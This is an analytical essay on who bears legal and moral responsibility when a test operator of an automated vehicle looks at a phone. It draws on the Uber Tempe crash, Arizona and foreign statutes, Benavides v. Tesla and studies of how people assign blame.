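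When the NTSB asked Apple about its rules, an Apple representative replied by email that "we do not have a policy related to phone use and driving," Fortune (2020) reported. A spokesman said the company expected its employees to follow the law. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that most employers had no policy on distracted driving, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Critical of Tesla, Apple in Probe of 2018 Crash* (2020).

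The drivers of the two other cars in the crash would have struggled to hold Apple liable. A vicarious liability claim would probably have failed because courts generally treat an ordinary commute as outside the scope of employment, and playing a game did not serve Apple's business. Apple had not sent its employee a message or asked him to reply to one, so a direct claim would have had to rest on Apple's supplying the phone without a rule about its use.

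The NTSB thought that a strict company policy might have prevented the driver from using his phone. It may be right, but California already banned handheld phone use at the wheel, and he appears from the records to have also played on his phone while driving on the four previous days. A company rule would not have added much to a law he was apparently ignoring unless the company had some way to detect violations.

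The NTSB made three recommendations that bear on employers. They have had little visible success:

| Recommendation in 2020 | Status |
|---|---|
| Apple should ban nonemergency phone use by anyone driving a company vehicle, using a company-issued device or communicating about work while driving | On the NTSB's priority list for 2021–2022; not among the priorities on its distracted driving page in March 2026 |
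| OSHA should make employers more aware of the need for a strong phone policy | Open in March 2026 |
| OSHA should use the general duty clause more often against employers who ignore distracted driving | Open in March 2026 |

The first entry comes from the NTSB's *2021–2022 Most Wanted List of Transportation Safety Improvements and Corresponding Safety Recommendations*. The 2026 page lists only selected recommendations, so the recommendation's absence from it does not show that Apple adopted a ban.

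The NTSB also asked Apple and other phone makers to block distracting functions automatically in a moving vehicle. Apple answered in 2022 that its phones could not reliably tell a driver from a passenger, so users had to turn on the driving mode themselves. The NTSB replied that passengers could switch the mode off, and classified Apple's response as unacceptable. It repeated the request in *Vehicle Collision with Stopped School Bus and Student Pedestrian* (2025). A testing company already knows who is in the driver's seat, so it can act without solving this problem.

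### Three employers compared

Suppose three companies each employ a test operator who works alone. At each company, the operator looks down at a work phone while the car is driving itself, and the car hits a cyclist whom an attentive operator would have avoided.

The first company bans phones and enforces the ban. It holds messages until the car is parked, but the operator picks up the phone to reread an old message. The second has the same written ban, but supervisors complain when a reply takes more than a few minutes. The third requires operators to answer within three minutes, even on the road. The table gives the likely result under each rule, assuming the courts treat the operator as the driver.

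| Rule | Bans phones and enforces the ban | Bans phones but expects replies | Requires replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability for the operator | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Direct negligence | Weak claim | Strong claim if records show the practice | Strong claim |
| OSHA | Violation unlikely | Violation likely if replying on the road is rewarded or practically necessary | Clear violation |
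| Federal trucking rule, if the vehicle were a heavy truck | Violation by the employer unlikely | Employer allows texting | Employer requires texting |
| British offense, if the phone is in the hand | Unlikely | Permitting, perhaps causing | Causing |
| Sender's duty under *Kubert* | No sender to blame | Depends on what the supervisor knew | Likely |

The first employer probably still has to compensate the cyclist, because the operator was careless on the job. Its ban helps it avoid penalties and punitive damages if it can prove that it enforced the ban. Useful evidence would include regular checks, discipline for violations and records showing that messages were actually delayed. A company that bans phones but rarely checks is in a weaker position, because the cyclist can accuse it of negligent supervision even if it never sent a message.

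Some evidence suggests that enforcement also prevents crashes. The Network of Employers for Traffic Safety, an employers' group, compared vehicle fleets in 2018 and found fewer crashes per mile at companies that banned phones, and considerably fewer where technology also disabled the phones. Companies that checked phone records after every crash did better than those that checked selectively. Careful companies probably differ in other ways too, so the phone rules may not account for the whole gap.

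The second employer's legal position depends most on evidence. Its written rules look the same as the first employer's, and it will probably say that the operator broke a clear rule. The cyclist's lawyers would want its message logs, performance reviews and reprimands. One impatient message from one supervisor might prove little about the company, but a year of complaints about slow replies would suggest that the operator was doing what the company actually expected and that the ban existed mainly to protect the company after a crash.

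The third employer is least able to dispute its practice, but it could argue that operators were free to pull over before answering. How free they were depends on the deadline. Suppose the route has a safe place to stop every ten minutes, messages arrive at random times, and typing time is ignored. With a three-minute deadline, an operator can wait for the next stop and still answer on time only if the message arrives in the last three minutes before that stop, which happens 30 percent of the time. For the other 70 percent of messages, the operator must read and answer while the vehicle is moving or miss the deadline. With a ten-minute deadline, the operator could answer every message while parked.

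## Who the law holds responsible when the operator looks away

Whether a test operator is legally driving while software steers depends on the state and the law a court is applying. In Arizona today, traffic law treats the software as the driver, but prosecutors can still charge the person in the driver's seat with a crime if somebody dies. The Tempe case never reached a jury, so no court divided responsibility between the operator and Uber. In a related case in 2025, a Florida jury divided fault between Tesla and a driver who had been looking for his phone.

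### Who counts as the driver in Arizona

In 2018, Arizona's traffic code defined a driver as someone who drives a vehicle or is in actual physical control of it. A test operator with hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake fits that definition reasonably well, even while software steers. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*, a 2015 order from the governor also required a licensed employee, contractor or other authorized person to "monitor and operate" test vehicles. There was therefore little doubt that Rafaela Vasquez was the driver when the Uber car hit Elaine Herzberg.

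In 2021, the Arizona Legislature complicated the question of who counts as the driver by adding a rule for automated cars while keeping its old definition of a driver. Under *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles*, an engaged automated driving system "is considered the driver or operator" when assessing compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws.

A company can run an automated test vehicle with a licensed human driver who can take over. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2813* (2021) defines a human driver as a person in the vehicle who performs all or part of the driving task in real time, and it counts monitoring the road as part of that task. A test operator is therefore a human driver, but the software is the driver for the purposes of traffic law.

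It is unclear who pays if a test vehicle runs a red light with an operator aboard. A company that wants to run cars without a human driver has to acknowledge in writing that it may receive the ticket, but a company that keeps an operator aboard does not. Software can't pay a fine. An officer might ticket the operator, who could reply that the software was driving.

An unfinished system may not qualify for the rule. The 2021 act covers hardware and software "capable of performing the entire dynamic driving task on a sustained basis." A prosecutor could argue that a prototype is not yet capable of this if it needs a person to catch its mistakes. The company could answer that the prototype performs the whole task for long stretches, though not reliably.

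The rule also covers only traffic and motor vehicle laws. Negligent homicide and endangerment belong to the criminal code, so the 2021 change would probably not have prevented the charges against Vasquez.

### Phone and screen bans

At the time of the Tempe crash, Arizona had no statewide phone ban that applied to Vasquez, the 44-year-old operator. A 2017 law covered only teenagers, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2318*. Tempe had its own ban, but police had to prove that the phone user posed a risk, according to Phoenix Magazine's *Explosive Sub-Text*. The city's definition of "using" a device also required holding it. Federal investigators placed Vasquez's phone in the center console and her lawyers placed it at her right knee, so the ban might not have applied under either account.

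In February 2019, Tempe City Council's *Ordinance No. O2019.07* removed the need to prove a risk by banning drivers from holding, typing on or manually operating a device unless the car was parked or lawfully stopped. The Arizona Legislature followed with a statewide ban, *28-914. Use of portable wireless communication device while driving*, which police have enforced with fines since January 2021. The fine for a first violation is $75 to $149.

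The state ban covers reading a text as well as typing one, and supporting a phone with any part of the body counts as holding it. But it has an exemption that matters a great deal to test operators. It doesn't apply to a device fixed to the vehicle, even temporarily, to relay work information between the operator and a dispatcher or software service. The Arizona Legislature's *28-963. Image display device* separately bans watching video at the wheel. For someone who legally counts as operating a moving car, the two statutes together produce these results:

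| What the operator does | Arizona law now |
|---|---|
| Reads Slack on a phone resting on a knee | Banned |
| Reads a dispatcher's message on a phone fixed to the dashboard | Allowed |
| Watches a show on a phone, fixed or not | Banned |
| Listens to a show through the car's speakers | Allowed |
| Talks to the office by fleet radio | Allowed |

Like the exception for mounted screens in Britain's phone ban, this exemption depends on where the device is. In the Uber car, NTSB investigators noticed a slot below the tablet that could hold a phone steady in view of the driver's seat, although the video did not show a phone in it. Under the current law, a work phone in that slot might count as temporarily fixed to the car, while the same phone on the operator's knee would not.

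The phone ban applies to a person who operates a motor vehicle, and the 2021 rule treats engaged software as the operator. Read literally, the two provisions allow a test operator to text while the software is driving. A court might reject that reading, since the state also requires a human driver who is able to take over, and a person who is texting is not obviously able to.

Florida's texting ban explicitly exempts the operator of an autonomous vehicle whose automated driving system is engaged, and Nevada has a similar exemption. These exemptions make sense for a finished system whose passengers don't have to watch the road, but they are poorly suited to a prototype because the operator's attention is the main protection against its mistakes.

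An exemption protects the operator only from a ticket. If the car hits somebody, a jury can still find that the operator was careless to read a message at that moment. The company's instruction to watch the road would be good evidence of what a careful operator does.

### Partial automation

The driver of a car with partial automation gets no such exemption in Arizona, because the system can't perform the whole driving task. Tesla's Full Self-Driving software is partial automation, so the person supervising it remains the driver.

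Elon Musk's December 2025 remark that drivers could text in some traffic did not change the law. He was answering an owner who had noticed that the car didn't warn them when they looked at a phone. Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Tells Tesla Owners To Text And Drive* (2025) pointed out that texting while driving was illegal in every state except Montana, where many local governments ban it. Musk may have been describing what the software would allow, but a customer could easily have taken his answer as permission.

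Police in Irvine, California, pulled over a Tesla driver who was using a handheld phone with Full Self-Driving on. According to New Santa Ana, a first violation of California's handheld phone ban has a base fine of $20, or about $160 with fees. A second within 36 months costs roughly $280 and adds a point to the driver's record. California lets drivers operate a mounted phone with a single tap or swipe, so a driver can acknowledge a message but can't type a reply.

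Tesla's test operators are in the same legal position as its customers when they test supervised software. In Arizona, an operator supervising a partially automated Tesla can get a ticket for reading a handheld phone, while an operator in a test car designed for Level 4 automation might not, even though both have to watch the road just as closely.

### The Tempe settlement, charge and plea

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within 11 days of the crash and did not disclose the terms. Vanian (2018), in *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*, observed that the settlement avoided a court precedent on liability for automated cars. Uber would probably have had to pay for its operator's carelessness anyway, so it had little to gain from a public trial about its own carelessness.

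The criminal investigation took much longer. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed the case to neighboring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest, because they had previously worked with Uber. On March 4, 2019, the Yavapai County attorney wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019).

Polk called the review very thorough but gave no reasons for the decision. The review took place before the NTSB finished its report on Uber's safety culture, and two years before Vasquez's lawyers said in a motion that Uber required her to follow Slack. The decision is therefore poor evidence of how prosecutors would treat a company they knew had required operators to reply to messages in moving cars.

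Arizona's criminal code lets prosecutors charge a company if its directors or a high-ranking manager authorized, commanded or recklessly tolerated criminal conduct on its behalf. Prosecutors might have been able to support a charge by proving that a senior manager knew operators read Slack at the wheel and still punished slow replies. A supervisor who did the same probably wouldn't have been senior enough.

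According to Phoenix New Times' *New Rules*, the governor's staff said shortly before the crash that a company operating a car with nobody inside would be responsible if it negligently killed someone and could be criminally liable "just like a person." This opinion did not bind prosecutors, but they would have had no operator to charge if the Uber had been driverless.

Polk's decision about Uber ended the conflict of interest, so the case returned to Maricopa County. On September 15, 2020, prosecutors there announced that they had charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded not guilty, and the court set a trial for February 2021, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020).

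Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment on July 28, 2023, so the case never went to trial. Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offense was an undesignated felony, which could become a misdemeanor if she completed probation. The Maricopa County Superior Court's amended *Probation Sentencing Order* (2023) classified it as neither dangerous nor repetitive, although she had two earlier felony convictions.

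At the hearing, the prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only," to watch the road. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that her lawyer, Albert Morrison, asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that a crash was inevitable once Uber had put her in the car alone. 12News reported that he also said the state government and Herzberg were partly responsible.

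### What negligent homicide requires

To convict someone of negligent homicide in Arizona, prosecutors must prove that the defendant caused another person's death with criminal negligence. This means that the defendant failed to notice a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and that this failure grossly deviated from the care a reasonable person would take in the situation. Civil negligence requires only a lack of reasonable care. An operator who glances briefly at a message might therefore be liable for damages but not guilty of negligent homicide.

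An employer's instruction could help the operator argue that she was not careless. If Uber punished slow replies, a reasonable operator might also have glanced at Slack now and then, though hardly for 26.5 seconds at a time. Prosecutors could point out that Uber had trained her to expect jaywalkers, so she had reason to know the danger no matter who was messaging her.

Fear of losing a job would not be a complete defense, because duress in Arizona requires a threat of immediate physical force.

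**Causation.** Prosecutors also have to prove that the death would not have happened if the operator had been careful. Polk doubted that the video showed what a person in the driver's seat would have seen, and recommended an expert analysis. The issue was important because Herzberg first becomes visible in the video about two seconds before impact. If an attentive operator could not have seen her any earlier, the speed and braking figures from the investigation give:

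- distance to Herzberg: 2 × 64.5 = 129 feet;
- distance left after allowing 70 feet for braking: 59 feet;
- time to notice her and brake: 59 ÷ 64.5 ≈ 0.9 seconds.

Many attentive drivers would need longer than that to stop short of her. But NTSB investigators visited the site at the same time of night and found that visibility was considerably better than in the video. An attentive operator would therefore probably have had more time, though how much was a question for a jury.

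Even if Vasquez had been instructed to read Slack, her inattention would still have been relevant to causation, because a death can have more than one cause. It would probably have remained relevant despite the software's failure, too. Arizona courts relieve a defendant of responsibility when an intervening event was unforeseeable and extraordinary, but Uber employed operators because it expected the software to fail.

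Clear proof that Uber had required Vasquez to read messages could have made the most difference at sentencing, because a judge can consider pressure that falls short of a legal defense. It would have made her less blameworthy than someone who chose to watch a show. The Maricopa County attorney said the sentence reflected mitigating and aggravating factors but did not explain how much Uber's conduct had mattered.

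Endangerment requires only recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury, not causing a death, so the plea made it unnecessary to argue about causation. In one respect this is a more serious accusation than criminal negligence, because a reckless person knows about the risk and ignores it. But Vasquez could have admitted endangerment whether she was watching a show or reading Slack, so the plea does not settle the dispute about the phones.

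### The Gardena prosecution

In December 2019, 21 months after Herzberg's death, a Tesla on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with vehicular manslaughter. The case was believed to be the first felony prosecution in the United States of a driver using partial automation.

Aziz Riad was a private motorist, and nobody had hired him to test the car or told him to answer messages. Autopilot was a finished product that required driver supervision, so he could hardly argue that the software was legally driving. He could argue only that he had reasonably trusted it, and that argument is difficult to make when the car's instructions require the driver to stay alert.

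He pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter in 2023 and received two years of probation. Vasquez received longer probation for a less serious offense, in a crash that killed one person instead of two. The cases involved different states and plea bargains, so it is risky to read much into the difference. Still, neither driver went to prison, and in both cases prosecutors charged the driver but not the company that made the software.

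Both cases ended in pleas, so they set no precedent on how far a driver may rely on automation. But they suggest that prosecutors will hold a person responsible for supervising a car even when its software made the first mistake.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Civil courts can divide responsibility more finely, because a jury can assign each party a percentage of the fault. The best-known recent example is *Benavides v. Tesla*. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing next to it.

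In August 2025, a federal jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, it set compensatory damages at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla owed only its own share of these, plus punitive damages:

- Benavides Leon's family: 0.33 × $59 million ≈ $19.5 million;
- Angulo: 0.33 × $70 million = $23.1 million;
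- punitive damages: $200 million;
- total: about $242.6 million.

McGee's share came to about $86 million. He had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Upholds $243M Verdict against Tesla in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*. Most of what Tesla owed was therefore punishment for its own conduct rather than compensation for the crash.

The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked three features:

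- geofencing, which would have prevented Autopilot from working on that road;
- a camera that checked whether the driver was paying attention;
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

They also argued that Tesla had misled McGee about how safe Autopilot was.

Tesla blamed McGee alone. Business groups supporting Tesla argued in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They added that braking for objects outside the lane would cause false alarms, and that large verdicts discourage companies from developing safety technology.

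The point about false alarms is serious, since hard braking has injured test operators too. The argument about industry custom is weaker for driver monitoring, because General Motors had been selling Super Cruise since 2017. That system monitored the driver with a camera and worked only on mapped highways. But a camera warning might not have stopped McGee, who already had his foot on the accelerator.

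Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The plaintiffs defended the verdict in September (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). On November 9, Tesla was still asking the court to vacate it (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

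The $200 million in punitive damages may be the most vulnerable part of the award. Florida usually caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, so the result depends on which compensatory figure a court uses. The $200 million is about 1.6 times the full $129 million, but 4.7 times Tesla's share of $42.6 million. If the cap is three times Tesla's share, the punitive damages fall to about $128 million and Tesla's total to about $170 million.

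McGee's 67 percent share of the fault reduced what Tesla owed because he didn't work for Tesla. A testing company that employs its operator gets no such reduction, since it normally has to pay for the operator's carelessness too. In Arizona, juries can also assign fault to the injured person. Suppose Herzberg's family had gone to trial, and a jury had set the damages at $10 million and assigned 20 percent of the fault to Herzberg, 50 percent to Vasquez and 30 percent to Uber. Uber would have owed $3 million for its own fault and $5 million for Vasquez's.

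The argument about driver monitoring could be stronger against a testing company than it was against Tesla. Uber already had a camera facing each operator but rarely checked the video. A jury might find this harder to excuse than failing to install a feature that most carmakers did not offer.

Other parts of the case apply less well to test vehicles. A test operator has been told that the software is unfinished, so it is harder to argue that marketing misled them. A prototype also has no ordinary customers whose expectations a court could use to decide whether it was defective. Someone injured by a test car would probably do better to argue that the company tested it carelessly. A requirement that operators read messages would then be evidence against the company, much as Musk's remark about texting could be evidence against Tesla in a lawsuit over a future crash.

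### Laws that move responsibility to companies

Some governments have passed laws that shift responsibility for automated driving, so that courts don't have to decide it case by case. Most of these laws concern cars that no longer need anyone to watch the road, and several don't cover test cars with an operator aboard.

| Law | Who takes on responsibility | Does it reach a test car with an operator aboard? |
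|---|---|---|
| Arizona's 2021 statute | The software, for traffic law; a company that runs cars without a human driver can receive tickets | Partly: the software may count as the driver, but no company has agreed to take the ticket |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The company behind an authorized self-driving car | No, if the operator is watching in order to intervene |
| California's 2026 notices | The company, for traffic violations | Apparently not |
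| Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving | The vehicle's holder and a technical supervisor | Yes, under separate rules for testing |

Britain's act lets the government authorize a car as self-driving and make a company answerable for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat, called the user-in-charge, then cannot be prosecuted for offenses such as speeding or careless driving that occur while the car drives itself. The user-in-charge must still take over when the car properly signals them to. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

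Under the act, a car travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings so that they can intervene immediately. A test operator monitors the car for that purpose, so the immunity doesn't apply. The operator can be prosecuted like any other driver for careless driving or using a handheld phone.

California addressed a narrower problem, which was that police could not ticket a car for a moving violation if nobody was at the wheel. In September 2025, an officer in San Bruno watched a Waymo robotaxi make an illegal U-turn and could only notify the company.

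Since July 1, 2026, California officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance that effectively treats the company as the driver, according to Teslarati's *California hits Tesla Cybercab and Robotaxi driverless cars with new law* (2026). The company must report each incident to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 if there was a collision. Repeated violations can lead to a smaller fleet or the loss of the company's permit. Because the notices are meant for cars with nobody at the wheel, an operator in a test car can presumably still be ticketed.

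A company's legal position can worsen when it removes the operator, even if the software has improved. This gives companies a reason to keep someone in the driver's seat whom the law can blame, whether or not that person can prevent a crash. This incentive is a good reason to judge an operator's job by what the person can do rather than by where they sit.

German law comes closest to covering the operator's job directly. A 2021 law requires autonomous vehicles in regular service to have a technical supervisor, who can switch the vehicle off or approve a maneuver remotely but doesn't have to watch it constantly. During tests of autonomous functions, however, the supervisor must be on site and monitor the vehicle continuously. Looking away from the vehicle to read a message conflicts with that duty, even if the supervisor's employer sent the message.

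German law also makes a vehicle's holder, usually its owner or the company that runs it, pay for injuries up to a fixed limit, even without proof that anyone was careless. A pedestrian injured by a test car can therefore claim against the company without proving that the operator was looking away from the road. The pedestrian's own carelessness can still reduce the payment.

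## How people assign blame between the operator, the company and the machine

Police officers, prosecutors and reporters apply their own ideas about blame to a crash long before jurors do in court. Psychologists study these ideas by having people read about an invented crash and rate how responsible each party is. The ratings show whom people tend to blame, which is not always the party that deserves it.

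### When the human and the machine both fail

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and Levine (2020) described cars with two drivers, each a person or a machine. One drove, and the other had to step in if the first made a mistake. In the cases most like the Tempe crash, the car headed for a pedestrian, neither driver swerved, and the pedestrian died. American participants rated the human and the machine (or its maker) separately, from 0 to 100.

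| Study | Participants | Sample | What they read | Extra blame for the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Online workers | Short description | 16.9 points |
| 2 | 382 | Online workers | Short description | 17.5 points |
| 3 | 389 | Online workers | Description in which swerving would kill one person instead of five | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 375 | Online workers | Imitation news article | 10.7 points |
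| 5 | 2,000 | Nationally representative | Imitation news article | 2.6 points |

People blamed the human more than the machine in every study, but only slightly more in study 5, which used a national sample. Study 4 had the same design, so the smaller gap in study 5 probably comes from the different sample. In study 5, the human scored about 68.5 for blame and the machine about 66. Converted into shares of fault, these scores give the human 68.5 ÷ (68.5 + 66) ≈ 51 percent, compared with the 67 percent that the jury in *Benavides* assigned to the driver, George McGee. However, the human in the study only failed to act, while McGee had bent down to look for his phone.

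Awad and Levine worried that juries would be too lenient with manufacturers, and suggested that federal law should set safety standards instead. Their national result supports that worry only weakly, but Study 1 supports it better. Participants rated the machine's blame at 68 when a machine filled both roles and at 57 when a human was supervising, although the machine made the same mistake in both cases. A company may therefore attract less blame by putting a person in the driver's seat, even if that person does nothing to prevent the crash.

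The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021) describes experiments led by Peng Liu in which people assigned more blame when the automation caused a crash than when the human did. This is compatible with Awad and Levine's findings because Liu's team compared crashes with different causes, whereas Awad and Levine compared two parties who had both failed in the same crash. Someone can judge a machine harshly for a crash it caused alone and still put most of the blame on the supervisor when both failed.

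### Drivers who could hardly have avoided the crash

In 2022, researchers at Delft University of Technology tested whether people blame drivers less for crashes the drivers had little chance of avoiding. They analyzed answers from 238 of the 250 people they recruited online. Each participant read one of five versions of a story in which a partially automated car drives well for a long time and then suddenly prompts the driver to take over. The driver fails to do so, and the car crashes.

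In one version the driver was attentive. In the others, the driver had been distracted for seconds or minutes, either by the entertainment system or by mind-wandering.

Participants held distracted drivers more responsible for the crash than attentive ones, by about ten points out of 100, even though they understood that distraction made drivers less aware of the road and so less able to take control and avoid the crash. They held the car and its manufacturer far less responsible than the driver, and did not blame either more when the driver was distracted.

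This may be fair. A drunk driver may also be unable to avoid a crash, but we blame the driver for getting drunk. The same reasoning applies to someone who chose to use the entertainment system, but not to someone whose mind wandered. Participants, however, blamed both about equally.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest difference of up to about ten points between the two. Participants also gave similar explanations for both, so some may not have considered how the distraction began. Most rarely or never drove cars with partial automation, so they may not have known how hard it is to keep watching.

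### A test driver looking at her phone

Copp, Cabell and Kemmelmeier (2021), in *Plenty of blame to go around*, used a story closer to a test operator's situation, based on the Tempe crash. Kate, a test driver with good reviews and 10,000 miles of experience, is looking at her phone when her employer's car kills a pedestrian crossing illegally. The researchers varied what the company had said about supervising the car. They ran the experiment with 310 people and then, with small changes, with another 260. The table shows the average responsibility participants assigned, on a scale from 0 to 100.

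| What participants read | Kate, study 1 | Kate, study 2 | Company, study 1 | Company, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company says a human must always supervise | 74 | 60 | 52 | 59 |
| No statement about supervision | 63 | 64 | 60 | 58 |
| Company says no supervision is needed | 61 | 50 | 64 | 57 |
| Self-driving mode is off | 74 | 65 | 40 | 34 |

Participants rated Kate's responsibility 11 to 13 points lower when her company had said that nobody needed to supervise the car than when it required supervision. Even without that requirement, they held her about as responsible as the company, and 45 to 49 percent thought she should be criminally responsible.

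Participants' ratings of the company's responsibility changed less consistently. In the first study, they held the company more responsible when it had said supervision was unnecessary, but in the second there was no reliable difference. Such a statement therefore seems to reduce blame on the operator without reliably increasing blame on the company.

The story left out why Kate was looking at her phone. Being allowed to look away is also different from being ordered to read something, so these results don't show how people would judge an operator who was answering a message from the company. Copp and colleagues could test that by changing one sentence of the story so that Kate is watching a show, reading an optional work message or answering a required one.

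### Studies from 2025 and 2026

The more recent studies below do not fill this gap, because none of them varied an employer's instruction to read or answer a message. No other study is known to have done so.

- Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with 628 people in total, published in 2025. Blame depended on whether an agent had broken a norm, not on whether it was a human or a machine.
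- Stewart and Gallegos (2025) studied how a manufacturer's advertising affects whom potential jurors blame.
- *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*, a trial with 6,200 participants that ended in March 2026, compared automated with conventional vehicles and varied what people learned about the purpose of tort law.

In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) surveyed 34 fire station staff in Himeji, Japan, who might supervise automated vehicles themselves. They asked about a crash involving an autonomous ambulance whose crew did not have to touch the wheel or pedals. For non-emergency driving, 21 respondents held the crew most responsible, eight chose the system or its manufacturer, and five chose the fire department. One respondent was unwilling to use the automation if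 drivers might be held responsible for its crashes.

The sample is tiny, but it suggests that workers don't always blame the company or the machine. The test operators in China who complained of carrying too much blame had done the job, which may explain why they saw it differently.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested where people shift blame when they cannot assign it to the software. They gave 199 mock jurors cases about generative AI, such as a faked kidnapping, and about a third assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then explained that the AI was not a legal person and asked the jurors to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system. Some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim in 27 to 73 percent of these cases, depending on how the researchers calculated it.

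Something similar could happen after a car crash. Suppose a juror would assign 40 percent of the fault to the operator, 30 percent to the company and 30 percent to the software. If the company takes on the software's whole share, it has 60 percent. If the operator and the company split that share equally, the operator has 55 percent and the company 45, even though there is no new evidence about the operator. None of Nguyen's cases involved driving, so it is unknown how often this would happen with a test car.

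### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it tends to take the blame, even if that person had little control over it. The term compares the operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame.

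One of her main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators turned off pumps that were cooling the reactor, which made the accident worse. But their instruments gave misleading readings of the amount of water in the system, and managers had ignored recurring problems with clogged filters. Early headlines still blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that people concentrated on those mistakes and paid too little attention to the designers and managers who had made them likely.

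Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and the accidents became public only after months of investigation. Elish therefore expects operators to become moral crumple zones mainly when an accident gets immediate publicity and the operator seems to have been able to prevent it.

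The Tempe crash fits that description. Footage of Rafaela Vasquez looking down appeared within days, and the Tempe police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. Northwestern Engineering's *Who Is Responsible When Autonomous Systems Fail* (2020) describes a talk in which Elish applied the idea to the crash because scrutiny had shifted from Uber to Vasquez while the company resumed testing.

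The surveys partly support Elish. The Delft participants still blamed drivers whom they considered less able to avoid the crash, as she would predict. But Copp's participants also held the company substantially responsible whenever the software was driving. In Tempe, the operator bore the criminal blame, while Uber settled with the family and the NTSB severely criticized the company.

Her argument also depends on what the operator could control. Vasquez could not control how the software classified pedestrians, whether the Volvo's emergency braking was on or how many people Uber put in the car, but she had much more control over whether to look at a phone. Blaming her for the software's failure would be a clear case of a moral crumple zone, but blaming her for a 26.5-second glance would not, unless her employer had left her little choice.

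### Was the NTSB inconsistent?

Marc Green, an expert witness, argues in Visual Expert that the NTSB contradicted its own findings on complacency when it named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. In *Death By Uber 4*, he argues that Uber had far more time, knowledge and money than Vasquez to prevent the crash, and that she reacted as most people would have in her position.

Green suspects that the NTSB named the operator's behavior as the probable cause because it came last before the crash. If so, the NTSB applied that test inconsistently. Elaine Herzberg walked into the car's path in the same few seconds, but the NTSB listed her crossing only as a contributing factor. The software also failed in those seconds, and the NTSB did not list that failure at all.

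Uber expected the software to fail and employed an operator to catch its mistakes, so one could reasonably treat the operator's inattention as the unexpected event and therefore the cause of the crash. But the NTSB's research review implies that an operator's attention is also bound to fail sometimes. If predictable software failures are treated as background conditions rather than causes, it is hard to see why predictable lapses of attention should not be.

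Green's argument that complacency is a circular explanation is weaker. He says we infer complacency from the crash and then use it to explain the crash. But the camera had recorded Vasquez looking down repeatedly before the crash, and experimenters have measured complacency in cockpit tasks where nobody crashed.

He also claims that her looking away made no difference, because very few supervisors would have avoided Herzberg even if they had been watching the road. The braking calculations don't support such a confident claim, and even late braking could have made the impact less severe. The claim also undermines part of his case against Uber, because if watching the road would hardly have helped, a second person watching it might not have helped much either.

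Green thinks the right question is why Vasquez felt comfortable looking away at all, rather than whether she was watching Hulu or reading Slack. His question is more useful for preventing the next crash, but her reason for looking at a phone matters a great deal in deciding how much to blame her.

### Three operators

A critic of Elish and Green could reply that although attention drifts involuntarily, operators choose to look at a screen. They also accept the job knowing that they have to watch the road, and they can refuse an unsafe instruction or pull over.

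Three hypothetical cases can test this reply. In each, an operator working alone misses the same pedestrian. The first operator is daydreaming, the second is watching a show, and the third is answering a message that the employer requires operators to answer on the road.

| Operator | What they could have done | What we could fairly ask of them |
|---|---|---|
| Mind wanders | Rested beforehand, taken breaks, reported drowsiness | All of these, but not unbroken attention for hours |
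| Watches a show | Left the phone in a bag | Exactly that |
| Answers a required message | Ignored it, pulled over, complained or resigned | Stop where possible, never look when danger is apparent, and object if they can afford to |

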